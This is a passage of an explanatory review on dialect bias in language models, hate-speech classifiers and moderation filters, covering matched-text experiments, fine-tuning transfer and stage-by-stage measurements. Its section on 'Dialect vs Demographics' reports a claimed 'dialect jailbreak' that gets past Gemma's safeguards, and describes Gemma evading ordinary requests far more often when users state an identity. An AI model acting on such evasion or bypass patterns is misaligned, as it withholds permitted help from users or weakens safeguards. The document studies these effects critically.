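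Bui and colleagues always showed the two versions together. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tested how much that matters. The researchers gave three models the 2,019 tweet pairs that Hofmann and colleagues had used and asked for scores from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, first for each tweet alone and then for both versions in one prompt. They measured the gap with Cohen's d:

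d = average difference between the two scores in a pair / standard deviation of those differences

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated tweets alone, the gap for how articulate a tweet was lay between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three, while the gap for determination was below 0.2. Side by side, most gaps grew. DeepSeek-V3's values of d rose by 52% on average. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* gives these average scores for the paired ratings:

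| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE and AAE | GPT-4o mini, SAE and AAE | DeepSeek-V3, SAE and AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84, 3.03 | 3.51, 2.87 | 3.31, 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 3.01, 2.61 | 3.13, 2.82 | 2.89, 2.30 |
| Laziness | 1.43, 1.72 | 1.76, 2.14 | 2.12, 3.02 |
| Determination | 3.01, 2.79 | 3.48, 3.20 | 3.03, 3.00 |
| Incoherence | 1.93, 3.14 | 2.80, 2.22 | 1.84, 3.24 |

GPT-4o mini's scores for incoherence favour AAE, which contradicts the paper's description of that model's results. Either the scores or the description is probably wrong.

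It makes sense that pairing would widen the gap, because two texts with the same meaning differ only in wording, and asking for separate scores encourages the model to find a difference. Real applicants also differ in experience and in what they say, which could make dialect matter less, but the experiment did not include pairs with different content.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of the increase. The models were told to rate the content of single tweets but to score paired tweets under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2", so they may have shifted from judging a text to judging its writer. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 40% of the requests to rate a single tweet but far fewer of the paired ones, so its two sets of scores cover different tweets. In other versions of Llama, pairing did not consistently increase the bias.

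The researchers also tried to remove the bias. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had originally given the SAE version. This narrowed the gap on about half the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time. In paired ratings, it narrowed the gap on four traits and widened it on eight. A developer who checked only single ratings could therefore overestimate how well the fix worked. An employer who used the model to rank applicants against each other might get more bias than before.

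Törnberg's design falls between the two, since his batches mixed both dialects but not as matched pairs. This may have made his gaps larger than they would have been with one text per prompt.

### Dialect shown or named

Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 described Black people favourably when the prompt named their race, but Bui and colleagues found that naming a dialect often produced more bias than showing text written in it. To name the dialect, they replaced the texts with labels such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". In the association task, naming and showing the dialect gave significantly different results in 44 of 60 comparisons, and naming produced more bias in 70% of those. In the decision task, the results differed in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming produced more bias in 88% of those.

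Naming AAE had a similar effect in the side-by-side experiment, mainly when the models compared two tweets. When they rated single tweets, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B showed slightly less bias with the label than without it. The printed prompt for the labelled pairs puts the SAE tweet first, so a preference for the first text could have contributed to the gap.

| What the prompt reveals | Study | Result |
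|---|---|---|
| The person's race | Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-4 chose favourable adjectives for Black people |
| A typically Black first name | Törnberg | "Hireable" rose by 3.1 points and "self-disciplined" fell by 6.0 |
| A German dialect by name | Bui and colleagues | Usually more bias than when the dialect was only shown |
| AAE by name | *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* | More bias in paired ratings for two of three models |

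These results fit Hofmann and colleagues' view that developers have acted against open racism but not against dialect prejudice. Törnberg suggests a version of this explanation, in which developers have a reason to correct name bias in hiring because auditors tend to check for it. However, the evidence for overcorrection is weak for Black names. All 19 models slightly favoured them for hiring, but the difference was not significant in any single model and was a tenth of the size of the dialect penalty.

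### A reversed effect

*Dialect vs Demographics* reports that users got better service by writing in a dialect than by stating their identity. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others the user gave no identity but wrote the request in AAE, SAE or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore.

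Qwen never refused and Gemma often did, but the study defines refusal broadly. Of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals, only 38 cited a policy. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt.

| User's message to Gemma | Evasions |
|---|---|
| Stated that the user was Black | 630 |
| Requested in AAE | 116 |
| Requested in SAE, no identity given | 95 |
| Requested in Singlish | 16 |

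The researchers call the effect a "dialect jailbreak" because they conclude that dialect gets past the model's safeguards. For AAE, that conclusion depends on comparing the first two rows. A matched guise test would compare the AAE request with the SAE request, and in that comparison AAE led to slightly more evasions. The white and Singaporean profiles together account for the remaining 848 evasions, so stating any of the three identities made Gemma much less likely to complete the task.

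The Singlish request did better than the SAE one, which is a real reversal, but the Singlish and AAE results each rest on a single wording. Every AAE request opened with "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the dialect from that of this sentence. The study also measured how models answer users, not how they judge job applicants, and a model could readily answer questions in AAE yet still score the writer as less hireable.

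Other measured differences were very small. Average similarity to a Wikipedia reference text differed by less than 0.01 between user groups. Responses were more negative in tone than those to SAE requests by 0.006 for AAE and 0.016 for Singlish, on a measure based on a probability from 0 to 1.

### Who writes the dialect text

The 2,019 AAE tweets came from real accounts, which makes them more natural than invented sentences. But the people who translated them into SAE often tidied them up too. One original reads "its about to go down nite nite". The SAE version adds the apostrophe, splits the text into sentences and standardizes the spelling of "night". In the paired test, the original scored 5 for incoherence and the translation 2, while both scored 3 for intelligence. Part of the incoherence gap may come from the punctuation, which has nothing to do with AAE grammar.

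Rewriting by rule avoids this problem because the researcher knows exactly what changed. But the researcher also decides how many features go into each sentence, and stereotyping rose with the number of AAE features in the 2024 study. A researcher who applies every rule that fits could therefore produce a larger gap than most speakers' own writing would. Törnberg's rules included dropping the final "g" and using "real" to mean "very", which are common in informal English well beyond AAE.

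The German study used encyclopedia text written in dialect, so carelessness or slang is less likely to explain its results. But few people write to an employer in the style of a Wikipedia article in Bavarian. Bui and colleagues note that Germans mainly speak their dialects and write them mostly in informal messages.

### Race or prestige

Comparing AAE with SAE cannot show whether a model is reacting to the writer's apparent race or to the dialect's low prestige, because AAE is associated with both. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada designed an experiment to separate the two effects. Their paper, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, won a best paper award at an AI ethics conference in October 2026.

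*Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes a study in which researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, which produced over half a million scores. The researchers measured how strongly each model associated the writer with adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady". They found that models can link different dialects with different stereotypes.

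The two Nigerian varieties make the design useful because both suggest a Black speaker but only one is a standard language. If models react mainly to race, both should do worse than SAE. If they react mainly to prestige, Nigerian Standard English should do about as well as SAE, and Pidgin should do worse. The three housing situations test whether bias increases as the relationship becomes closer. Baugh's telephone study covered only the first situation, a landlord's response to a possible tenant.

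An older result suggests that writers can be marked down even when they use a standard variety. Agbeleoba, in *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, found that GPT-4 rated Nigerian English as less professional and treated its local features as errors, even though Nigeria's educated elite and national news media use it. The study had only four text samples, each in two versions, so its evidence is only suggestive.

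An employer can find at least some dialect bias without access to the probabilities a model assigns to words, since Törnberg found large gaps in ordinary yes-or-no answers. Abdullah told Smith (2026), in an interview in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that covert bias lies in those probabilities and that ordinary tests of a model's output will therefore miss it. That is true of some tests, such as one that only looks for openly racist statements.

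### What the comparisons suggest about the corpus

Törnberg attributes the AAE gaps to attitudes "encoded in training data at scale". The agreement among models from nine organisations fits that explanation, since their training corpora probably overlap a great deal. But the agreement could also come from the further training that all 19 models went through after pretraining, because the people who judge answers at different companies may share the same prejudices. Developers also sometimes train one model on another's output, which could spread a bias from a single source.

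A better comparison would set each model's dialect gap beside the amount of AAE in its corpus. Researchers cannot do this with the recent tests because the developers of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek have published their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but not the full pretraining text. They could instead test models such as OLMo, whose corpus Deas and colleagues examined. But models with different corpora usually differ in other ways too, as T5 and RoBERTa do, and a dozen models would be too few to separate all the influences.

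Results for the German dialects count against the simple explanation that too little text causes the bias, but not decisively. Bavarian and Alemannic have millions of speakers, while Saterfrisian has only about two thousand, so the web almost certainly has far less Saterfrisian text. If scarcity were the main cause, the models should have been much more biased against Saterfrisian, but Bui and colleagues found only small differences between the dialects. For "careless", the average scores for all seven fell between 0.70 and 0.90. However, even Bavarian may be too rare in a corpus for a model to learn it well, and the models may have recognised only that a text was in some German dialect, not which one.

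The scarcity of AAE in training data more easily explains a different finding. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models favored SAE continuations even when the preceding text was in AAE. A model trained on far more SAE than AAE would probably do this whether or not it had learned anything bad about AAE speakers.

The results for named dialects are stronger evidence of prejudice. A prompt that only states that someone writes in Alemannic contains no Alemannic, so the bias cannot come from misreading the dialect. The most likely source is what people write about dialect speakers, presumably much of it in standard German, and adding more Alemannic to the training data would not remove those remarks. The experiment does not show when the models learned the association, because Bui and colleagues tested them only after developers had trained them to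 follow instructions.

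## Hate-speech classifiers and bias from task labels

Online platforms use hate-speech classifiers to decide which posts to remove or send to a human moderator. Developers usually train these classifiers on hand-labelled posts. In 2019, two research teams found that training on such posts led classifiers to flag African American English (AAE). This is the best-documented case of a dialect gap that comes from task data rather than a pretraining corpus.

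### How AAE tweets came to be labelled offensive

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labeled by paid online workers. The first, from 2017, contains 24,783 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The second, from 2018, contains about 100,000 labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

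The researchers ran the dialect classifier on every tweet and compared its AAE score with the workers' labels. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the 2017 collection and 0.35 for "abusive" in the 2018 collection. It was much weaker for the more serious labels, at −0.06 for hate speech and 0.14 for "hateful".

Such a correlation could arise because the workers misjudged harmless AAE or because the collections contain an unusual sample of it. The 2017 collection came from a Twitter search for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary, and 77% of its tweets are labeled "offensive". Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, explain that AAE is over-represented there because some of the search terms are common in the dialect. The search therefore found AAE tweets containing those terms and missed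 most of what AAE speakers write.

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets they had held back.

| Training data | Label wrongly given | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 collection | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 collection | neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 2018 collection | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 collection | normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

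An error here means that the classifier disagreed with the workers. The classifier gave the offensive label to nearly half of the AAE tweets that the workers had not called offensive. It had learned to treat signs of the dialect as signs of offence, and was not just copying individual mistakes. The classifiers made the opposite error more often on White-aligned tweets, letting through ones that the workers had objected to.

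The researchers then applied the 2017 classifier to other tweets. It assigned the label "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for AAE tweets and 18.5% for White-aligned ones. On tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the figures were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. This gap is smaller, as one would expect when many African Americans tweet partly or wholly in Standard American English (SAE). It is still useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the dialect classifier.

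### Classifiers without any pretraining

Sap and colleagues started their classifiers from word representations learned on a large body of general text, so some bias could have come from that text. To rule this out, Davidson and colleagues used logistic regression on words and short phrases, without pretrained representations, so their classifiers learned only from the labelled tweets.

They trained classifiers on five collections and applied them to tweets by people who wrote mainly in black-aligned or mainly in white-aligned language.

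| Who labelled the collection | Label predicted | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists, 2016 | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Paid workers, 2017 | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Researchers, 2017 | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Paid workers, 2018 | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

A skewed web corpus cannot explain these gaps, because no web corpus was involved. A simple shortage of AAE cannot explain them either, since the largest gap came from the collection in which AAE was over-represented. The activists' labels did no better than the others, although the activists were chosen for their expertise.

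Vocabulary explains part of the difference. One reclaimed racial slur appeared in 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. To account for this, Davidson and colleagues also compared tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with that slur, the classifier trained on the 2017 workers' labels marked 41.8% of black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 34.7% of white-aligned ones, but it marked a smaller share of them as hate speech (57.8% compared with 64.5%). Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the 2018 collection marked 7.4% of the black-aligned ones as hateful, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

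Most of the gaps shrank in this comparison, but many remained. The remaining gaps could reflect other words or real differences in how abusive the tweets were, because nobody had labelled these tweets by hand. The dialect classifier also relies partly on the same vocabulary that hate-speech classifiers flag.

### Telling annotators about dialect

To find out whether the labellers themselves contributed, Sap and colleagues showed 1,351 tweets to new groups of paid workers. One group saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each group judged every tweet. For the AAE tweets, they answered "yes" at these rates:

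| Information given with the tweet | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The experiment reverses the matched guise test by keeping the words the same and changing only the information about the speaker. The fall from 42.5% to 33.1% must therefore come from how people interpreted the words, regardless of the sampling. Only the information about race made a significant difference to whether the tweet offended the workers personally.

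Some of the tweets should be labelled offensive, because the researchers deliberately included tweets from the toxic categories. Some workers may also have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as white. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels to see how much of the gap would disappear.

According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a later study by Sap and others found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. Such ratings can also affect pretraining when developers filter web text with a toxicity classifier trained on them.

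### Moderation models in 2025 and 2026

The older kind of classifier is still in use and still shows the gap. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a publicly available model fine-tuned on labelled comments. It gave 10,000 AAE tweets an average toxicity score of 0.279 and 10,000 SAE tweets an average of 0.148. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced much of the difference. The two sets contained different tweets, and Ghimire assumed that all were harmless, so some of the gap may reflect the tweets' content rather than their dialect.

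*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by using matched texts to test filters that check requests to image generators. GPT-5.4 translated 4,616 SAE prompts, about half of them harmful, into AAE and four other varieties. The table gives results for NSFW-T, an open fine-tuned filter, and for OpenAI's commercial Moderation API.

| Variety | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts flagged by OpenAI |
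|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singapore English | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged harmless AAE prompts twice as often as their SAE versions. One prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in SAE and 0.92 in AAE. The SAE version with random typing errors scored 0.04. Kim and colleagues added enough errors to make the text differ from the original as much as the AAE translation did, by a standard measure of similarity, so unfamiliar text alone does not explain the result.

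OpenAI's filter almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any variety, but it missed slightly more harmful ones in AAE. It detected 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian. A filter can therefore avoid over-flagging a dialect and still give people less protection from abuse written in it. Native speakers did not check the translations, and some changed more than the grammar. In the AAE version of a prompt about a boy on a skateboard, for example, he does "a sick jump trick and stuff".

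Researchers have tested commercial moderation tools for dialect bias much less than open ones. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and content about Black people, and often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. This bias concerns what a text mentions, but an AAE speaker's post may not mention any group.

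To look for the cause, Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, on training sets of equal size with different shares of dialect. When the training set contained only SAE prompts, the false-flag rates for the five dialects differed from the SAE rate by an average of 11.5 points. When 1% of the training prompts (about 40) were in dialect, the gap fell to about 0.1 points.

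Every filter started from the same pretrained model, so the task data determined whether the finished filter had a gap. But the task was unusually easy. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and the best filters told them apart almost perfectly. The same translator also produced the dialect prompts for both training and testing. Forty examples would probably not be enough for real posts by AAE speakers.

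### Does bias from pretraining reach a fine-tuned classifier?

Modern classifiers usually start from a pretrained model, so bias transfer is possible. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named this idea in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* and tested it on RoBERTa, one of the models in which Hofmann and colleagues later found covert dialect bias. Steed's team measured bias in the pretrained model, changed the model in various ways, fine-tuned it and measured bias again.

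The researchers used two tasks. In the first, the classifier identified people's occupations from 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The researchers compared how often it correctly recognised, for instance, female and male surgeons. In the second, it identified toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages, and they compared how often it wrongly flagged comments that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people.

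In the unchanged model, bias before and after fine-tuning was moderately correlated, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. This looks like transfer, but both the web and the labelled data reflect the same society, so the same stereotypes could have entered twice. To separate the two sources, the researchers fitted an equation to the results for occupations:

log(bias after fine-tuning) = β₀ + β₁ × (bias before) + β₂ × (share of "she" biographies) + adjustments

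The share of "she" biographies is their proportion of the labelled data for that occupation, and the adjustments account for differences between model versions and test sentences. β₂ was larger than β₁, whereas the reverse would be expected if pretraining were the main source of bias. When the share of "she" biographies rose by 10%, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men rose by 6.5%. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by the amount a debiasing method had achieved for nurses changed that ratio by only 0.5%.

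In the toxicity task, pretraining mattered more. A one-standard-deviation rise in the model's negative associations with a group correlated with 3.7% more false flags. A 10% rise in the share of toxic mentions of the group in the labelled data correlated with 6.3% more false flags.

The interventions also showed that the classifiers had learned most of the pattern of bias from the task data. When Steed and colleagues skipped pretraining, the pattern across occupations still correlated at 0.93 with that of the pretrained version. For toxicity, the correlation was 0.64.

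However, pretraining made the bias harder to remove. When the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned the groups from the labelled data, the pretrained classifier kept almost the same pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.93. Without pretraining, the correlation was 0.09. The pretrained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and the researchers suspect it learned this from insults on the web.

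Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the two tasks with BERT, a similar model, and also found that the labelled data mattered more. Balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation did not help, but deleting the 75 words that the model associated most closely with "he" and "she" reduced the bias. Dialect would be harder to remove this way because it involves grammar as well as vocabulary, and an application stripped of its grammar would be unreadable.

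### When bias survives clean labels

The deleted comments point to a limit of fine-tuning: it can correct only what the labelled data covers. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why with a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight. After each labelled example, training changes a weight by

change = learning rate × (label − prediction) × value of the feature

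Suppose a tool for scoring applicants starts with a weight of −2 on habitual "be", and an employer fine-tunes it on 5,000 applications. If none of them contains habitual "be", the feature's value is always 0, so fine-tuning leaves the weight at −2. Even if all 5,000 labels are fair, the tool will still penalise the next applicant who writes "she be working late". The result is less clear-cut in a neural network, which shares weights between features, but the same problem can arise.

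Salman and colleagues showed with image classifiers that a bias from pretraining can persist after fine-tuning. They pretrained a model to tell dogs from cats, using photographs in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. They then fine-tuned it on photographs without people. The model was still more likely to label a picture "dog" when a person was in it.

In another test, the researchers put a yellow square on some of the dog pictures used for pretraining. The model stayed sensitive to the square after fine-tuning on pictures without it. Adding the square evenly across all categories of the fine-tuning data removed the effect when fine-tuning could change the whole network, but not when it could change only the last layer. Developers sometimes retrain only the last layer because it takes less computation, and this evidence suggests that doing so makes them more likely to keep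 an old bias. These experiments used images, and most tested biases that the researchers had planted or amplified.

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 2018 tweet collection while training it to ignore dialect, then fine-tuned it again on the 2017 collection without that constraint. The final classifier left 81.2% of a large set of AAE tweets unflagged, compared with 78.8% for a classifier trained only on the 2017 collection.

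That gain is small, and some of it may not come from the debiasing. When Jin and colleagues combined the 2018 tweets with other hate-speech data in the first step and left out the debiasing, the final classifier did about as well, at 81.0% to 81.1%. Freezing everything except the last layer in the second step, which might have protected the earlier correction, lowered the figure to 64.8%. The researchers suggest that a frozen model is too inflexible and relies on crude cues. Their experiment changed an intermediate round of fine-tuning without changing the pretraining corpus.

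### Prompted models keep their pattern of bias

Prompting a model does not change its weights. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple tested what happens to bias when a model is prompted, in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024). The same team extended the work in *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025). They used Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.

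Each of the test's 3,160 sentences mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. The score for each of 40 occupations is the percentage of male pronouns for which the model chooses it minus the percentage of female ones. If a model chooses "nurse" for 30% of male pronouns and 80% of female ones, the score is −50 points. The researchers measured this first by having the model continue the text, and then by asking it a multiple-choice question.

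The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. An occupation that the model had linked with women before the question was still linked with women afterwards. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, changed more:

| Model | Continuing the text | Answering a question | Answering after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
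| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |

In the larger Llama, the gap fell by half or more while the correlation stayed high. A correlation of 0.94 therefore means that the pattern survived, and says nothing about how much bias was left. (Both papers print the same figures for Mistral and Llama 3 8B when answering a question, probably through a copying error, so the table omits Mistral.)

Instructions had a limited effect. Asking Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality reduced its average gap from 27.8 to 25.8 points, and asking it to embrace misogyny raised it to 32.8. For every model and instruction, the correlation with the original pattern stayed at 0.92 or more. Sivakumar and colleagues tried several other prompting methods for reducing bias, and none worked consistently.

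These models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the first measurement did not reflect pretraining alone. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore also tested versions without instruction training and again found strong correlations. In a separate set of questions about other traits, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion, but as low as 0.42 for nationality. The researchers make no causal claims about any of these results.

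### Why the results can all be true

Fine-tuning on many labels changes the model's weights and can override what the model had learned about features that appear in the labelled examples, but its associations with features missing from those examples may survive. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the associations remain, and the prompt can only change how much they affect the output.

Part of the contrast also comes from how the studies measured bias. Steed and colleagues compared two different kinds of score, such as pronoun probability and classifier accuracy, which tends to lower a correlation. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same score on the same sentences before and after prompting, which tends to raise it. The gap between 0.43 and 0.94 therefore exaggerates the difference between fine-tuning and prompting, though the experiments without pretraining suggest that the two methods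 do differ.

Employers need to know how a supplier built a screening tool. If the supplier fine-tuned a model on thousands of past hiring decisions, the employer should check first whether recruiters marked down applicants who wrote in AAE, and then whether the data contained enough AAE to correct anything the model had learned earlier. If the supplier prompted a general model, the model still has whatever it learned about AAE speakers from pretraining or human feedback when it scores an applicant, and asking for fairness in the prompt is weak protection.

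This conclusion is less certain for dialect than for gender. Most transfer tests concern pronouns or named groups, and Steed and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to bias against AAE. Jin and colleagues and Kim and colleagues studied dialect, but neither team measured a pretrained model's prejudice against AAE speakers and then tested whether it carried over to a finished tool. Törnberg's prompted models showed large dialect gaps, and Barnhart and colleagues found covert bias in Llama 3 before they applied their own preference training. These findings are consistent with dialect bias carrying over to prompted tasks as gender bias does, but the two studies tested different models.

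## Measuring the dialect gap at each stage of model building

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang looked for differences between African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) at four stages: tokenization, pretraining, scoring by reward models, and use. Yang found a difference at each stage and concluded that the bias accumulates from one stage to the next.

Most of the measurements use ReDial, a set of 1,200 problems in programming, logic, arithmetic and planning. Each problem has an SAE version and a version that AAE speakers wrote. Yang trained no models, so the study can show where the two dialects differ but not when the difference arose.

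### Extra tokens

Yang ran seven tokenizers, including those of GPT-2 and GPT-5, on the tweet pairs Hofmann and colleagues had used. The AAE tweets averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than their counterparts, or about seven more per 100 words. Unusual spellings explain some of this, but leaving out "is" also raises the average, because it removes a word that takes only one token.

Another comparison used a rule-based program to rewrite sentences into five dialects. The last column shows the dialect version's perplexity divided by the SAE version's, so a value of 2 means that the models' uncertainty per token doubled.

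| Dialect | Length in tokens, compared with SAE | Perplexity, relative to SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Appalachian English | longer | 2.10 |
| AAE | longer | 3.13 |
| Chicano English | longer | 1.46 |
| Indian English | shorter | 3.99 |
| Singapore English | shorter | 4.92 |

The two dialects that needed fewer tokens than SAE were the hardest for the models to predict, so token counts are a poor guide to how well a model handles a dialect. Yang also points out that the counts loosely follow the incomes of the dialects' speakers, but with only five dialects this could easily be a coincidence.

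To test whether tokenization causes the accuracy gap, Yang gave nine models the problems one character at a time, which bypasses the usual tokenization without changing the models' weights. If tokenization caused the gap, the gap should have narrowed, but it widened in five models and narrowed in four. In 93% of the pairs, the models were also still more uncertain about the next token in the AAE version.

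The result makes it unlikely that the way the tokenizer splits a user's text is the main problem. The tokenizer could still contribute during pretraining, because all nine models had learned from text split in the ordinary way. If it breaks up AAE words at that stage, the model could learn them less well, and spelling them out later would not fix that.

Research on other languages also suggests that token counts are only a limited explanation for poor performance. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects. In all 50 model-subject combinations, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word, and the relationship was statistically significant in 24. But languages that are rare in training data also tend to need more tokens, so scarcity could explain both the higher token counts and the lower accuracy. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites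 pretraining experiments with different tokenizers, in which tokens per word did not always predict model performance.

### What a gradient measures

During pretraining, a model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. The gradient gives, for each weight in the model, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, so two texts with similar gradients would change the model in similar ways.

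Yang compared gradients by their cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

similarity of *a* and *b* = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / ( √Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*² )

Suppose a model had only two weights. If two texts had gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), their similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96, so they would change the model in almost the same way. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real gradients contain billions of numbers, so Yang compressed each one to 8,192 numbers using a random method that roughly preserves the similarities.

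The test used nine base models, which had pretraining but no instruction training. Similarity averaged 0.35 between the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem, and 0.57 between two unrelated SAE problems. Yang takes this to mean that the AAE version of a text is harder for models to learn from than an unrelated text in SAE.

That reading looks doubtful beside Yang's own control, which replaced the AAE version with a damaged copy of the SAE problem.

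| Text compared with an SAE problem | Average gradient similarity |
|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem, 5% of characters swapped for others | 0.50 |
| The same problem, 5% extra characters inserted | 0.47 |
| The same problem, 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem, random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same problem, every other letter a capital | 0.29 |

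By this measure, every altered copy was less similar to the original than an unrelated problem was. Capital letters don't change a problem's meaning, but they changed the gradient at least as much as AAE did. The measure evidently responds strongly to a text's surface form, so changes other than dialect can also produce a low score.

*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), which developed the method, found the same thing in weaker models. It compared each of 1,000 web pages with a translation or a slightly damaged copy. In smaller models, several kinds of altered copy scored no higher than unrelated pages, and some scored lower. As models became more capable, the copies began to score higher than unrelated pages. Yang's base models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, so a much larger model might treat the AAE and SAE versions as more alike.

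The 0.57 figure may also be unusually high. ReDial's programming problems all use the same placeholder name for a function, and its planning problems list numbered steps in a fixed format, so two unrelated problems can share much of their wording. That would make their gradients similar. Kazdan and colleagues drew their unrelated pages from a general collection of educational web text, where shared wording should matter less.

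Yang's main comparison changes dialect and content at once. A cleaner test would compare an SAE problem with its own AAE version and with the AAE version of a different problem. Both comparisons would pair SAE with AAE, so any advantage for the matched pair would have to come from its shared content.

Even if the low similarity were reliable, it would not mean that AAE is harder to learn. Kazdan and colleagues regard texts with similar gradients as near duplicates, so that a model gains little from training on both. By that reasoning, a developer could treat the 0.35 similarity as a reason to include AAE text, since the model would learn something from it that it would not learn from SAE text.

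### The loss on AAE text

The second pretraining measurement is easier to interpret. All nine base models had a higher loss on AAE than on SAE, by 0.56 nats per token on average and by 0.47 to 0.66 in individual models. A nat is the unit of loss when the formula uses natural logarithms. Since *e* to the power of 0.56 is about 1.75, a model with a perplexity of 20 on the SAE problems would have a perplexity of about 35 on the AAE versions.

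This would be expected if the models had seen little AAE, and the corpus counts by Deas and colleagues suggest that they had. But other changes to a text also raise perplexity. Dropping 15% of the characters roughly doubled it on the same problems, and inserting 5% extra characters raised it almost as much as AAE did. The AAE versions may be hard to predict because the dialect was rare in the training corpus, or because these rewrites are unusual even for AAE. The speakers were rewording logic puzzles and programming exercises, which few people write in AAE.

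Yang also asked whether the gradient differences were concentrated in problems the models got wrong. Across all nine models, the correlation between gradient similarity and correct answers was −0.013, and Yang concludes that better accuracy would not remove the difference. However, the correlation was negative in the three Gemma and three Llama models but reached +0.19 in the largest Qwen model, so the results partly cancel out in the average.

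### Reward models and the dialect of the question

Yang also tested ten reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Each model scored the correct answer to every ReDial problem twice, once with the question in SAE and once in AAE. A reward model unaffected by dialect would have given the same score both times.

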